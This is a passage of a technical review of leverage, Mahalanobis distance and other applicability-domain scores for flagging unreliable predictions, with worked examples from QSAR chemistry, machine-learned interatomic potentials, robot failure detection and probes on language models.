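Chemists have a regulatory reason to define this domain. The European Union's chemicals law, REACH, lets companies use QSAR predictions when test data are insufficient, provided they can justify the model's validity. Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues (2012) explain in *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models* that validity rests on five principles the OECD adopted in 2004, the third of which is a defined domain of applicability.

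The principle leaves the choice of method open. According to *GenoITS*, a paper on software for predicting genetic toxicity, the OECD's guidance discusses leverage alongside ranges, distances and structural similarity. *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models* (2025) found that 32 of the thyroid disruption models it covered, about 37%, still did not explicitly define a domain.

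Chemists often show leverage in a Williams plot. Each point is a molecule, with its leverage on the horizontal axis and its standardized residual on the vertical axis. A vertical line marks the warning leverage, usually 3p/n, and horizontal lines mark the cutoffs for large residuals, often at three standard deviations. A molecule to the right of the vertical line with a small residual is unusual but well predicted. A molecule to the left with a large residual is poorly predicted even though its leverage is below the warning value.

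A new molecule has no residual until its property is measured, so in deployment only its leverage, the horizontal position on the plot, is available. Plots that combine training and test molecules can also mislead, because higher leverage tends to shrink training residuals and enlarge test residuals.

### Did flagged molecules have larger errors?

Sahigara and colleagues compared several domain methods on two neural networks that predict how strongly a chemical accumulates in fish. Each network used five descriptors and 378 training molecules. One test set held 95 molecules split off at random from the same collection, and the other held 108 from a different collection, the EPI Suite.

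They used Mahalanobis distance from the training mean, which ranks molecules in the same order as leverage, and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the training distances. For comparison, they took each molecule's average distance to its five nearest training molecules and set the threshold the same way. The table shows the results with city-block distance, which sums the absolute differences between descriptors. "Extra error" is the root-mean-square error of the flagged molecules minus that of the unflagged molecules, in log units.

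| Network and test set | Flagged by Mahalanobis distance | Extra error | Flagged by nearest neighbours | Extra error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First network, random split | 6 | −0.17 | 7 | 0.03 |
| First network, EPI Suite | 5 | 0.16 | 11 | 0.94 |
| Second network, random split | 5 | −0.33 | 2 | 0.53 |
| Second network, EPI Suite | 6 | −0.28 | 8 | 0.31 |

In three of the four tests, the networks predicted the molecules flagged by Mahalanobis distance better than the rest. They predicted the molecules flagged by the nearest-neighbour method worse than the rest in all four tests, though only barely in the first. The flagged groups are so small that one or two molecules can decide the result. The choice of distance also mattered, since flagging did not help the second network when Sahigara and colleagues measured the distance to neighbours with the Mahalanobis formula.

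Correcting for correlation between inputs, leverage's main advantage over simpler distances, didn't help here. Straight-line distance from the training mean flagged 12 and 11 EPI Suite molecules, with extra errors of 0.75 and 0.37.

On the random split, Mahalanobis distance flagged 5% to 6% of molecules, about as many as its threshold implies. Errors were lowest on the EPI Suite molecules accepted by a method based on the local density of training molecules, but that method rejected more than 40% of the EPI Suite set. It also rejected about 30% of the random split, whose molecules should be ordinary.

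Sahigara's doctoral thesis, *Tools for Prediction of Environmental Properties of Chemicals by QSAR/QSPR within REACH*, tested leverage itself, among other methods, with a threshold of 2.5 times the average training leverage. Besides the same two networks, the thesis covers two linear regressions, one for how strongly chemicals bind to soil and the other for how fast they break down in air.

The thesis also introduced a nearest-neighbour method, which Sahigara, Ballabio and colleagues later published in *Defining a novel k-nearest neighbours approach to assess the applicability domain* (2013). It gives each training molecule its own distance threshold and flags a new molecule that falls outside all of these thresholds. The table shows root-mean-square errors, calculated from the individual errors listed in the thesis, with the number of flagged molecules in brackets. The nearest-neighbour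 column uses straight-line distance.

| Model | All test molecules | Flagged by leverage | Flagged by nearest neighbours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accumulation in fish, first network | 0.60 (of 95) | 0.77 (4) | 0.69 (6) |
| Accumulation in fish, second network | 0.63 (of 95) | 0.20 (3) | 1.01 (3) |
| Binding to soil, linear regression | 0.45 (of 54) | 0.30 (2) | none |
| Breakdown in air, linear regression | 0.48 (of 211) | 0.49 (9) | 0.56 (9) |

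Each method flagged 18 molecules in total. The molecules that leverage flagged had clearly larger errors for only one of the four models, and one molecule, hexachlorobenzene, accounts for that result. Without it, the other three molecules flagged for that model have an error of 0.46, below the average. In the soil test, leverage flagged two molecules, including DDE, a breakdown product of the insecticide DDT. Most of the other methods that flagged anything in that test also flagged DDE, yet the model's prediction for it was off by only 0.01.

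For the two linear regressions, this is roughly what the theory predicts. A molecule exactly at the threshold would have a leverage of 0.12 in the soil model and 0.06 in the air model. If the linear model is correct, its typical error would be only 6% and 3% above σ, respectively. A typical error estimated from nine molecules is uncertain by about a quarter, so the tests couldn't have detected such a small increase. They could only have revealed a large failure of the linear model outside the domain, and none appeared.

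A model's applicability domain can also contain regions where the model does badly. *Rethinking the applicability domain analysis in QSAR models* (2024) examined five published models and found that most of the predictions that domain methods wrongly marked as reliable were in the groups of molecules with the highest error rates. The paper recommends checking any domain method against the model's errors before relying on it.

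### Leverage beside a forest or a network

Chemists now often compute leverage on the descriptors but predict with a different kind of model. *Linear Residual Network Modeling for Anti-HIV-1 Activity Prediction and Docking-Validated Design* (2026) does this for a neural network that predicts how well compounds act against HIV. *Machine Learning Prediction of Transthyretin Binding for Thyroid Hormone Transport Disruption* (2026) treats predictions as reliable if the leverage is at most 3(p+1)/n, where p here is the number of descriptors, excluding the constant.

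In these cases, leverage still measures how unusual the descriptors are, but the formula σ√(1+h) no longer gives the prediction error. A random forest, for example, averages many decision trees, and each tree's prediction stays constant beyond the outermost training values. A forest trained on y = x² between −1 and 1 would therefore predict about 1 at x = 3, where the true value is 9. Leverage would rightly flag that input, but its size would not indicate the error of about 8. A forest may also hardly use some descriptors, and an extreme value on one of those raises the leverage while barely affecting the prediction.

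*Explainable Multi-Isoform QSAR, PubChem Concordance, and Applicability-Domain-Guided Prioritization* (2026) combines leverage on 100 descriptors with structural similarity and the distance to the five nearest training molecules, which reduces its dependence on any one check. With that many descriptors, the distance to neighbours may contribute more than leverage, because the 3(p+1)/n leverage threshold would flag almost no ordinary molecules in a large, roughly normal dataset.

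### Molecules measured after training

A random split is an easy test, because close relatives of most test molecules usually remain in the training set. In practice, chemists use a model on newly designed molecules. Hosni, Gillet and Marchese Robinson (2026) reproduced this situation in *Explicit Applicability Domain Calculations Can Help Determine When Uncertainty Estimates Are Less Reliable*, using company data from Syngenta, which makes crop-protection products. At several points in time, they trained a random forest on all the molecules measured by then and tested it on the next batch.

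They flagged molecules by nearest-neighbour distance, not leverage. They described each new molecule by 1,024 yes-or-no structural features and calculated its average distance to the three most similar training molecules. They did the same for every training molecule, fitted a normal distribution to those averages, and flagged a new molecule if its average fell in the top 5% of that distribution.

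The first dataset had about 22,000 measurements of logP, which describes how a compound divides between an oily solvent and water. The four test batches each held between 231 and 341 molecules. Prediction errors were larger for flagged molecules in every batch. Across four measures of accuracy, just over half of the comparisons were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

The forest also produced prediction intervals meant to contain the measured value 68% of the time. The intervals met this target for unflagged molecules in two of the four batches and came very close in another, but they never met it for flagged molecules. The flag therefore helped to show where the model underestimated its uncertainty.

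The second dataset had about 5,000 molecules, and the task was to predict whether a compound's half-life in soil exceeded 100 days. Most measures of accuracy were lower for flagged molecules in three of the four batches, but none of these differences was significant. The AUROC for separating the two classes was no lower for flagged molecules in any batch. The batches were smaller, with 110 to 215 molecules each, so a real difference could have gone undetected.

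In the Syngenta tests, the rule flagged between 15% and 39% of molecules, far more than the nominal 5%. The new molecules did differ from the old ones, so the excess flags were not necessarily false alarms. Still, a chemist who set aside every flagged prediction would lose up to 39% of all predictions.

The flagged share varied even more in public data that Hosni and colleagues also split by time. In one collection of 12 prediction tasks, the rule flagged 57% to 96% of the later molecules. In another, the Tox21 toxicity data, it flagged only 2% to 4%, too few to establish any difference in accuracy. Across both collections, the forests classified unflagged molecules better than chance in 76% of runs, compared with 46% for flagged ones.

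These results are good evidence that distance from the training data can predict errors on future molecules, at least for some properties. They don't show whether leverage would too, because the two scores can disagree. A new family of molecules that falls between two older families can have low leverage even if no training molecule is close to it. Leverage can also be high for a molecule at the edge of the data that has several near-copies in the training set.

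A fair comparison would set both thresholds on held-out molecules and then test both scores on the same later batches. Held-out molecules would matter for leverage here because the smallest soil training set has only 4,366 molecules for 1,024 structural features. The training molecules would have an average leverage of 0.23, while ordinary new molecules would average about 0.31 if the features were normally distributed.

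## Use in working systems with learned features

The chemists in the previous section had to wait for a laboratory to measure each new molecule, but researchers who simulate materials can compute the right answer for any input their model receives. They can therefore check a warning score against the model's actual error. Robotics researchers make a cruder comparison because they mostly see only whether the robot completed its task.

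### The extrapolation grade

An interatomic potential uses the positions of a group of atoms to predict their energy and the force on each one. A simulation needs these forces at each of thousands of small steps. Quantum-mechanical calculations give accurate forces but are slow, so researchers train a fast model on the results of a limited number of these calculations. If the simulated atoms move into an arrangement unlike the training data, the researcher can run the slow calculation on that arrangement and add the result to the training set.

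Podryabinkin and Shapeev proposed a score for this purpose in *Active learning of linearly parametrized interatomic potentials* (2016). Their potential is linear in its m parameters, so every arrangement of atoms supplies a row of m numbers, as in a design matrix. The calculation has three steps:

1. From the training rows, choose the m rows that form the square matrix A with the largest absolute determinant. These rows are the active set.
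2. Write the new row x as a weighted sum of the active rows, with weights c₁, …, cₘ.
3. Take the largest absolute weight. This is the extrapolation grade, γ.

Replacing active row j with x multiplies the determinant by cⱼ. A grade above 1 therefore means x would enlarge the determinant, and no training row can have such a grade. The leverage of x, with the active set as the design matrix, is the sum of the squared weights, so it lies between γ² and mγ².

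Unlike leverage on the full training set, the grade doesn't depend on the number of training rows. For the straight line fitted earlier on [−1, 1], the active set consists of the two end points. At x = 3 the grade is about 2 with either 100 or 10,000 training points, while leverage falls from 0.28 to 0.0028. This makes a fixed threshold possible, but one outlier can make it unreliable. With one point at x = 10 added to the 100, the grade at x = 5 is only 0.55, although leverage there is almost ten times the training average.

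Several simulation programs compute the grade. By default, QuantumATK saves an arrangement as a candidate for training if its grade exceeds 1, and stops the simulation to retrain the potential if the grade exceeds 3. *The MLIP package* (2020) describes software that collects every arrangement whose grade exceeds a threshold the user sets. GPUMD's *compute_extrapolation* command does the same for another type of potential, once the user has extracted an active set from the training data.

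Podryabinkin and Shapeev call simulations with this safeguard "completely reliable", which is too strong. The grade can keep a simulation within the range of the training data, but like leverage, it can't detect a poor fit within that range.

*Accelerating high-throughput searches for new alloys with active learning of interatomic potentials* (2018) extends the grade to potentials that are nonlinear in their parameters. If the rows of A hold the derivatives of the energy with respect to the parameters, the grade is related to gradient leverage.

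### Prediction rigidity

Bigi, Chong and colleagues (2024), in *A prediction rigidity formalism for low-cost uncertainties in trained neural networks*, derived last-layer leverage another way, by asking how much worse a model would fit its training data if it had to give a different prediction at x. In linear regression, moving that prediction by ε raises the sum of squared training residuals by at least ε²/h(x). In the height and arm span example, the minimum increase for a change of 1 is 100 for the average person, whose leverage is 0.01, but only 0.27 for the person at (3, −3), whose prediction the data hardly constrain.

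Bigi and colleagues estimate the variance of a neural network's prediction by multiplying the input's last-layer ridge leverage by a constant, which they calibrate on examples with known outcomes.

The formula was tested on recorded data. On QM9, a collection of about 130,000 small organic molecules, the predicted variance matched the mean squared error in groups of 100 molecules over several orders of magnitude. In another test, a model of California house prices was trained and calibrated only on homes far from the ocean. The formula gave higher error estimates for homes near the ocean, and these were close to the actual errors.

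Ensembles of separately trained networks gave better probability forecasts than the single network on seven of nine standard regression datasets, though some of the differences were within the noise. The other two results are weak evidence about leverage alone, because the measure also rewards accurate predictions, and on at least one of those datasets the single network was much more accurate than the ensemble.

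*Prediction rigidities for data-driven chemistry* (2024) found a similar agreement between estimated and actual errors in total energy for three neural potentials of different designs.

### Checking the scores against force errors

Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz (2026) make the most direct comparison of these scores in *A latent-space extrapolation grade built into graph atomic cluster expansion foundation potentials*. They added a Mahalanobis score to GRACE, a family of neural potentials trained on a wide range of materials, and released it with the potentials. The score adds at most about 6% to a simulation's running time.

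The method divides the features of each chemical element's training atoms into up to 16 clusters. A new atom's score is its Mahalanobis distance from the nearest cluster's mean, divided by that cluster's threshold. The threshold is the median training distance plus three standard deviations, estimated in a way that outliers hardly affect. Atoms that score above 1 are flagged, including 2–5% of the training atoms.

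The scores were compared on three smaller GRACE networks, all trained on the same 30,000 structures from the OMat24 collection. Actual force errors were computed for about 550,000 atoms in held-out OMat24 structures and 360,000 atoms from SMAX, a collection with more extreme structures. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the force error on individual atoms. Because the force on an atom also depends on its neighbours, each score is averaged over the atom and its neighbours.

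| Score | Features | OMat24 | SMAX |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disagreement between three networks | none | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Mahalanobis | Compressed description | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Mahalanobis | Compressed description, unit length | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Extrapolation grade, by cluster | Compressed description, unit length | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Mahalanobis | Last hidden layer | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| Extrapolation grade | Last hidden layer | 0.14 | 0.51 |

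The "compressed description" starts from 7,194 numbers that the network computes about an atom's surroundings and reduces them to 128 by a fixed random projection. With both formulas, it did better than the last hidden layer.

The last hidden layer did badly because all 65 of its features depend on only 17 numbers. An atom with seven neighbours already has 18 independent coordinates, so different surroundings can produce the same features. Lysogorskiy and colleagues constructed pairs of surroundings, with 50 neighbours each, that had practically identical features. The neighbours' positions typically differed by about 5.9 ångströms, more than twice the usual distance between neighbouring atoms in aluminium. The network's design makes this feature collapse possible even before training.

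Last-layer prediction rigidity, computed on the same hidden layer, correlated less strongly with force error than either the Mahalanobis score or the extrapolation grade did. Differences between the tests could explain the apparent conflict with the earlier results. Bigi and colleagues expected their method to work best with a wide last layer, and they tested total energies rather than forces. They also reported averages over groups of molecules, which hide how much individual errors scatter around the estimate.

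Disagreement between the three networks was clearly the best predictor of error, but it took three times as much computation. *Active learning strategies for atomic cluster expansion models* (2022) had found that ensembles and the extrapolation grade performed comparably for an earlier type of potential. At least for GRACE, the scores that need less computation are considerably less accurate.

The score with the second-highest correlations did not detect stretching in any of the six elements tested. When a crystal is stretched until its atoms lose contact, the compressed description shrinks to zero, which lies inside the broad spread of the training features. Scaling the features to unit length and adding the logarithms of the original lengths as three extra features fixed this but slightly lowered the correlation. Choosing by correlation alone would therefore have favored the version that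 missed stretching.

An unflagged atom can still have a large error. With eight clusters per element and no averaging over neighbours, the threshold left 83% of OMat24 atoms and 49% of SMAX atoms unflagged. Of these unflagged atoms, 12% in OMat24 and 27% in SMAX had force errors above 0.5 electronvolts per ångström.

Lysogorskiy and colleagues also tested full-size potentials. One trained only on OMat24 flagged 28.9% of SMAX atoms. The average force error was 8.4 electronvolts per ångström for flagged atoms and 0.12 for the rest, though a few extreme structures accounted for much of the difference. A potential also trained on SMAX flagged only 3.0% of the atoms.

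The score was less useful close to the training data. On a benchmark of about 215,000 crystals, it flagged 20% of them. Removing these lowered the average energy error from 17.7 to 16.3 millielectronvolts per atom, which implies an average of about 23 for the flagged crystals. In a test on the thermal conductivity of 103 materials, it flagged two, both of which the potential had predicted accurately.

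### Robot arms

A vision-language-action model takes camera images, the robot's current position and a written instruction, and produces a short sequence of movements. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether last-layer Mahalanobis distance can warn that such a model is about to fail. The tests used X-VLA, with 0.9 billion parameters, and π0.5, with 3.6 billion.

The last layer has a separate feature vector for each planned movement. Seligmann and colleagues compute a mean and covariance for each position in the sequence from the fine-tuning data, and take the largest distance as the score. Both models generate movements from random noise, which also affects the features. The detector uses the same noise sample every time so that only the observation can change the score.

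Each task has its own threshold, set from 20 successful attempts with a target false-alarm rate of 5%. With the ranking method, the threshold is the highest of the 20 scores, so a single success with an unusually high score can make it too high to catch most failures.

| Task | X-VLA: failures caught | X-VLA: false alarms | π0.5: failures caught | π0.5: false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
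| Blocks | 7% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Drawer | 96% | 7% | 61% | 12% |
| Kitchen | 100% | 7% | 1% | 5% |
| Stack T | 87% | 0% | 53% | 0% |
| Mixer | 89% | 17% | 24% | 0% |

The table leaves out a sixth task, Cups, because one model's published rates are probably a misprint. They are identical to the other model's rates, even though the two models' other results on that task differ.

The false-alarm rates average 5%, as intended, but some are based on very few successful attempts. Each model made about 80 attempts per task, of which about 60 remained after calibration. For X-VLA on Stack T, the published accuracies imply that only about one of those 60 succeeded, so its 0% false-alarm rate is almost uninformative.

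The share of failures caught ranged from 1% to 100%. A badly placed threshold explains part of this range. On Blocks, the distance caught only 7% of X-VLA's failures, yet the area under its precision–recall curve, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was 0.83 out of 1. The model also mattered. On LIBERO-Plus, a large simulated benchmark with four groups of tasks, the distance caught every X-VLA failure, with false-alarm rates between 1% and 7%. For π0.5, it caught only 20% to 44% of failures, with false-alarm rates between 4% and 6%.

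Seligmann and colleagues pair the distance with a second signal, which measures how much each new plan differs from the previous one where they overlap. The combined detector raises an alarm if either signal crosses its threshold. For π0.5 on Kitchen, this raised the share of failures caught from 1% to 89%, and the false-alarm rate from 5% to 12%. The detector can still miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction, because the features and the movements may both look ordinary.

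These were laboratory tests with real robots, not a deployment. Handing control to a person after an alarm remains future work.

### A robot that reads gauges

In *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026) studied a robot that points a camera at gauges in offices and industrial sites. They trained one network to predict the next video frame in successful readings and another to do so in known failures, such as a blocked gauge, using only 14 videos for each. A video counts as OOD if its score is above the threshold for both networks.

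The thresholds were calibrated on videos of 45 successes and 37 failures. The test set had the same numbers of each, plus 53 out-of-distribution videos with problems such as glare, shadow or blur. Mahalanobis distance flagged all 53, whether the thresholds were meant to accept 90%, 95% or 100% of ordinary videos.

The reported accuracy on successes and known failures was exactly 90%, 95% and 100% at those thresholds. The first two figures can't be rates on the test videos, since 90% of 45 is 40.5 and 90% of 37 is 33.3. The calibration videos would give those two figures by construction, so the false-alarm rate on new videos is unclear. That rate matters because a detector that flagged every new video would also catch all 53 OOD ones.

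Ho and colleagues warn that the distance overfitted the calibration set and could flag valid readings that merely look different. Having too few videos for the number of features would cause this, as in the earlier simulations with thousands of variables. Adding a ridge-like constant or reducing the number of features made the score more stable but made ordinary and OOD videos hard to tell apart.

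The team preferred a score that measures the gap between the predicted and actual features of the next frame. At the 90% threshold, it correctly classified 91% of OOD videos, 92% of known failures and 91% of successes. They used this score instead of Mahalanobis distance in a live demonstration on a Boston Dynamics Spot robot. Each classification took about three minutes, mostly because the networks ran on a remote computer.

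### Text classifiers and linear probes

Text classifiers built on language models offer the same choice of features as GRACE. In *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Chen, Bi and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model with 110 million parameters. They computed Mahalanobis distance on benchmark texts with either the vector that feeds the final classifier or an average over all words and layers. Using the average raised the mean AUROC from 0.967 to 0.993.

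Nearly all of the gain was in detecting changes in style. For a sentiment classifier trained on short extracts from film reviews, the AUROC for detecting full-length reviews rose from 0.699 to 0.976. For news topics missing from the training data, it rose only from 0.834 to 0.838. The averaged features also contain much more information about length. A classifier trained to predict sentence length from them was right 91% of the time, compared with 49% for the usual vector. A sentiment model may handle long reviews well, so some of the extra detections would flag harmless changes.

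A linear probe is a simpler case. It is a linear model fitted to a network's frozen features, for example to predict whether a language model's answer is wrong. Because the features are frozen, they form a true design matrix and the linear formulas apply. High leverage then means that the labeled examples hardly constrain the probe's output for a given text. It doesn't measure how reliable the language model's answer is.

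The number of labeled examples matters a lot for probes because language models have many features. The smaller version of RoBERTa has 768 features, so a least-squares probe with a constant term has 769 columns. If the features are roughly normal, the formulas from earlier sections give these values.

| Labeled texts | Average training leverage | Average leverage of ordinary new texts | Typical error at that leverage |
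| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.77 | 3.3 | 2.1σ |
| 10,000 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.04σ |

With 1,000 texts, the probe's typical error on ordinary inputs is twice the noise, and a threshold taken from the training rows would flag almost every input. A ridge constant reduces both problems but biases the predictions. Many probes use logistic regression to predict a yes-or-no label. For these, each row also needs the weight q(1 − q) from the Laplace approximation, where q is the predicted probability of a yes.

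### Keeping the reference data current

The systems differ in what an operator has to collect before the alarm can work.

| System | Source of the reference statistics | Source of the threshold | Furthest use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extrapolation grade | Active set of training rows | Fixed value, such as 1 or 3 | Released software |
| GRACE score | Training atoms, or a sample of them | Training distances in each cluster | Released software |
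| VLA-FAIL distance | Fine-tuning data | 20 successes per task | Laboratory robots |
| Gauge inspection | Calibration videos | 45 successes and 37 failures | Recorded videos |

GRACE sets its threshold without fresh data, which is risky for rare elements. A cluster can have as few as 132 atoms for 131 features. All of its training atoms would then be at almost the same distance from the mean, and ordinary new atoms would be much farther away. Lysogorskiy and colleagues partly guard against this by giving a cluster with too little data the largest reliable threshold for the same element. They also say that turning the score into a probability of error requires independent reference calculations from the user's own field.

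Any update that changes a network's features makes the stored mean and covariance wrong. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 1 and 0.01, and retraining swaps them. The predictions can stay the same, but with the old covariance the average squared distance of ordinary inputs rises from 2 to about 100. The operator has to run the reference data through the new network, recompute the statistics and set the threshold again.

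For the two robot models, collecting the features on one task took 60 to 67 minutes, and computing the statistics took another 3. Getting the training data may be a larger obstacle, since people who download a model often don't have it. Each GRACE potential comes with its own statistics, so users don't need the training data to compute them. Its files also include the distribution of training distances, so users can change the threshold without running the network again.

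An operator can also update the reference data too early. In an experiment on aluminium, Lysogorskiy and colleagues pushed simulated atoms towards arrangements with high scores. After saving each arrangement, they widened the covariance until the arrangement's highest score fell to 1.25 or below, so that the simulation would move towards different ones. They left the potential unchanged during the search. Retraining it on 200 of these arrangements gave an average force error of 18 millielectronvolts per ångström on liquid aluminium, compared with 38 after retraining on 200 from an ordinary simulation. The potential retrained on the high-scoring arrangements was slightly worse below about 700 kelvin.

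Adding new inputs to the covariance before retraining the model makes sense when the aim is to collect varied data. In an alarm it would be a mistake, because it lowers the score without reducing the model's error. The drop in leverage from h to h/(1+h) given earlier reflects a gain in accuracy only if the model has also learned the outcome for that input.
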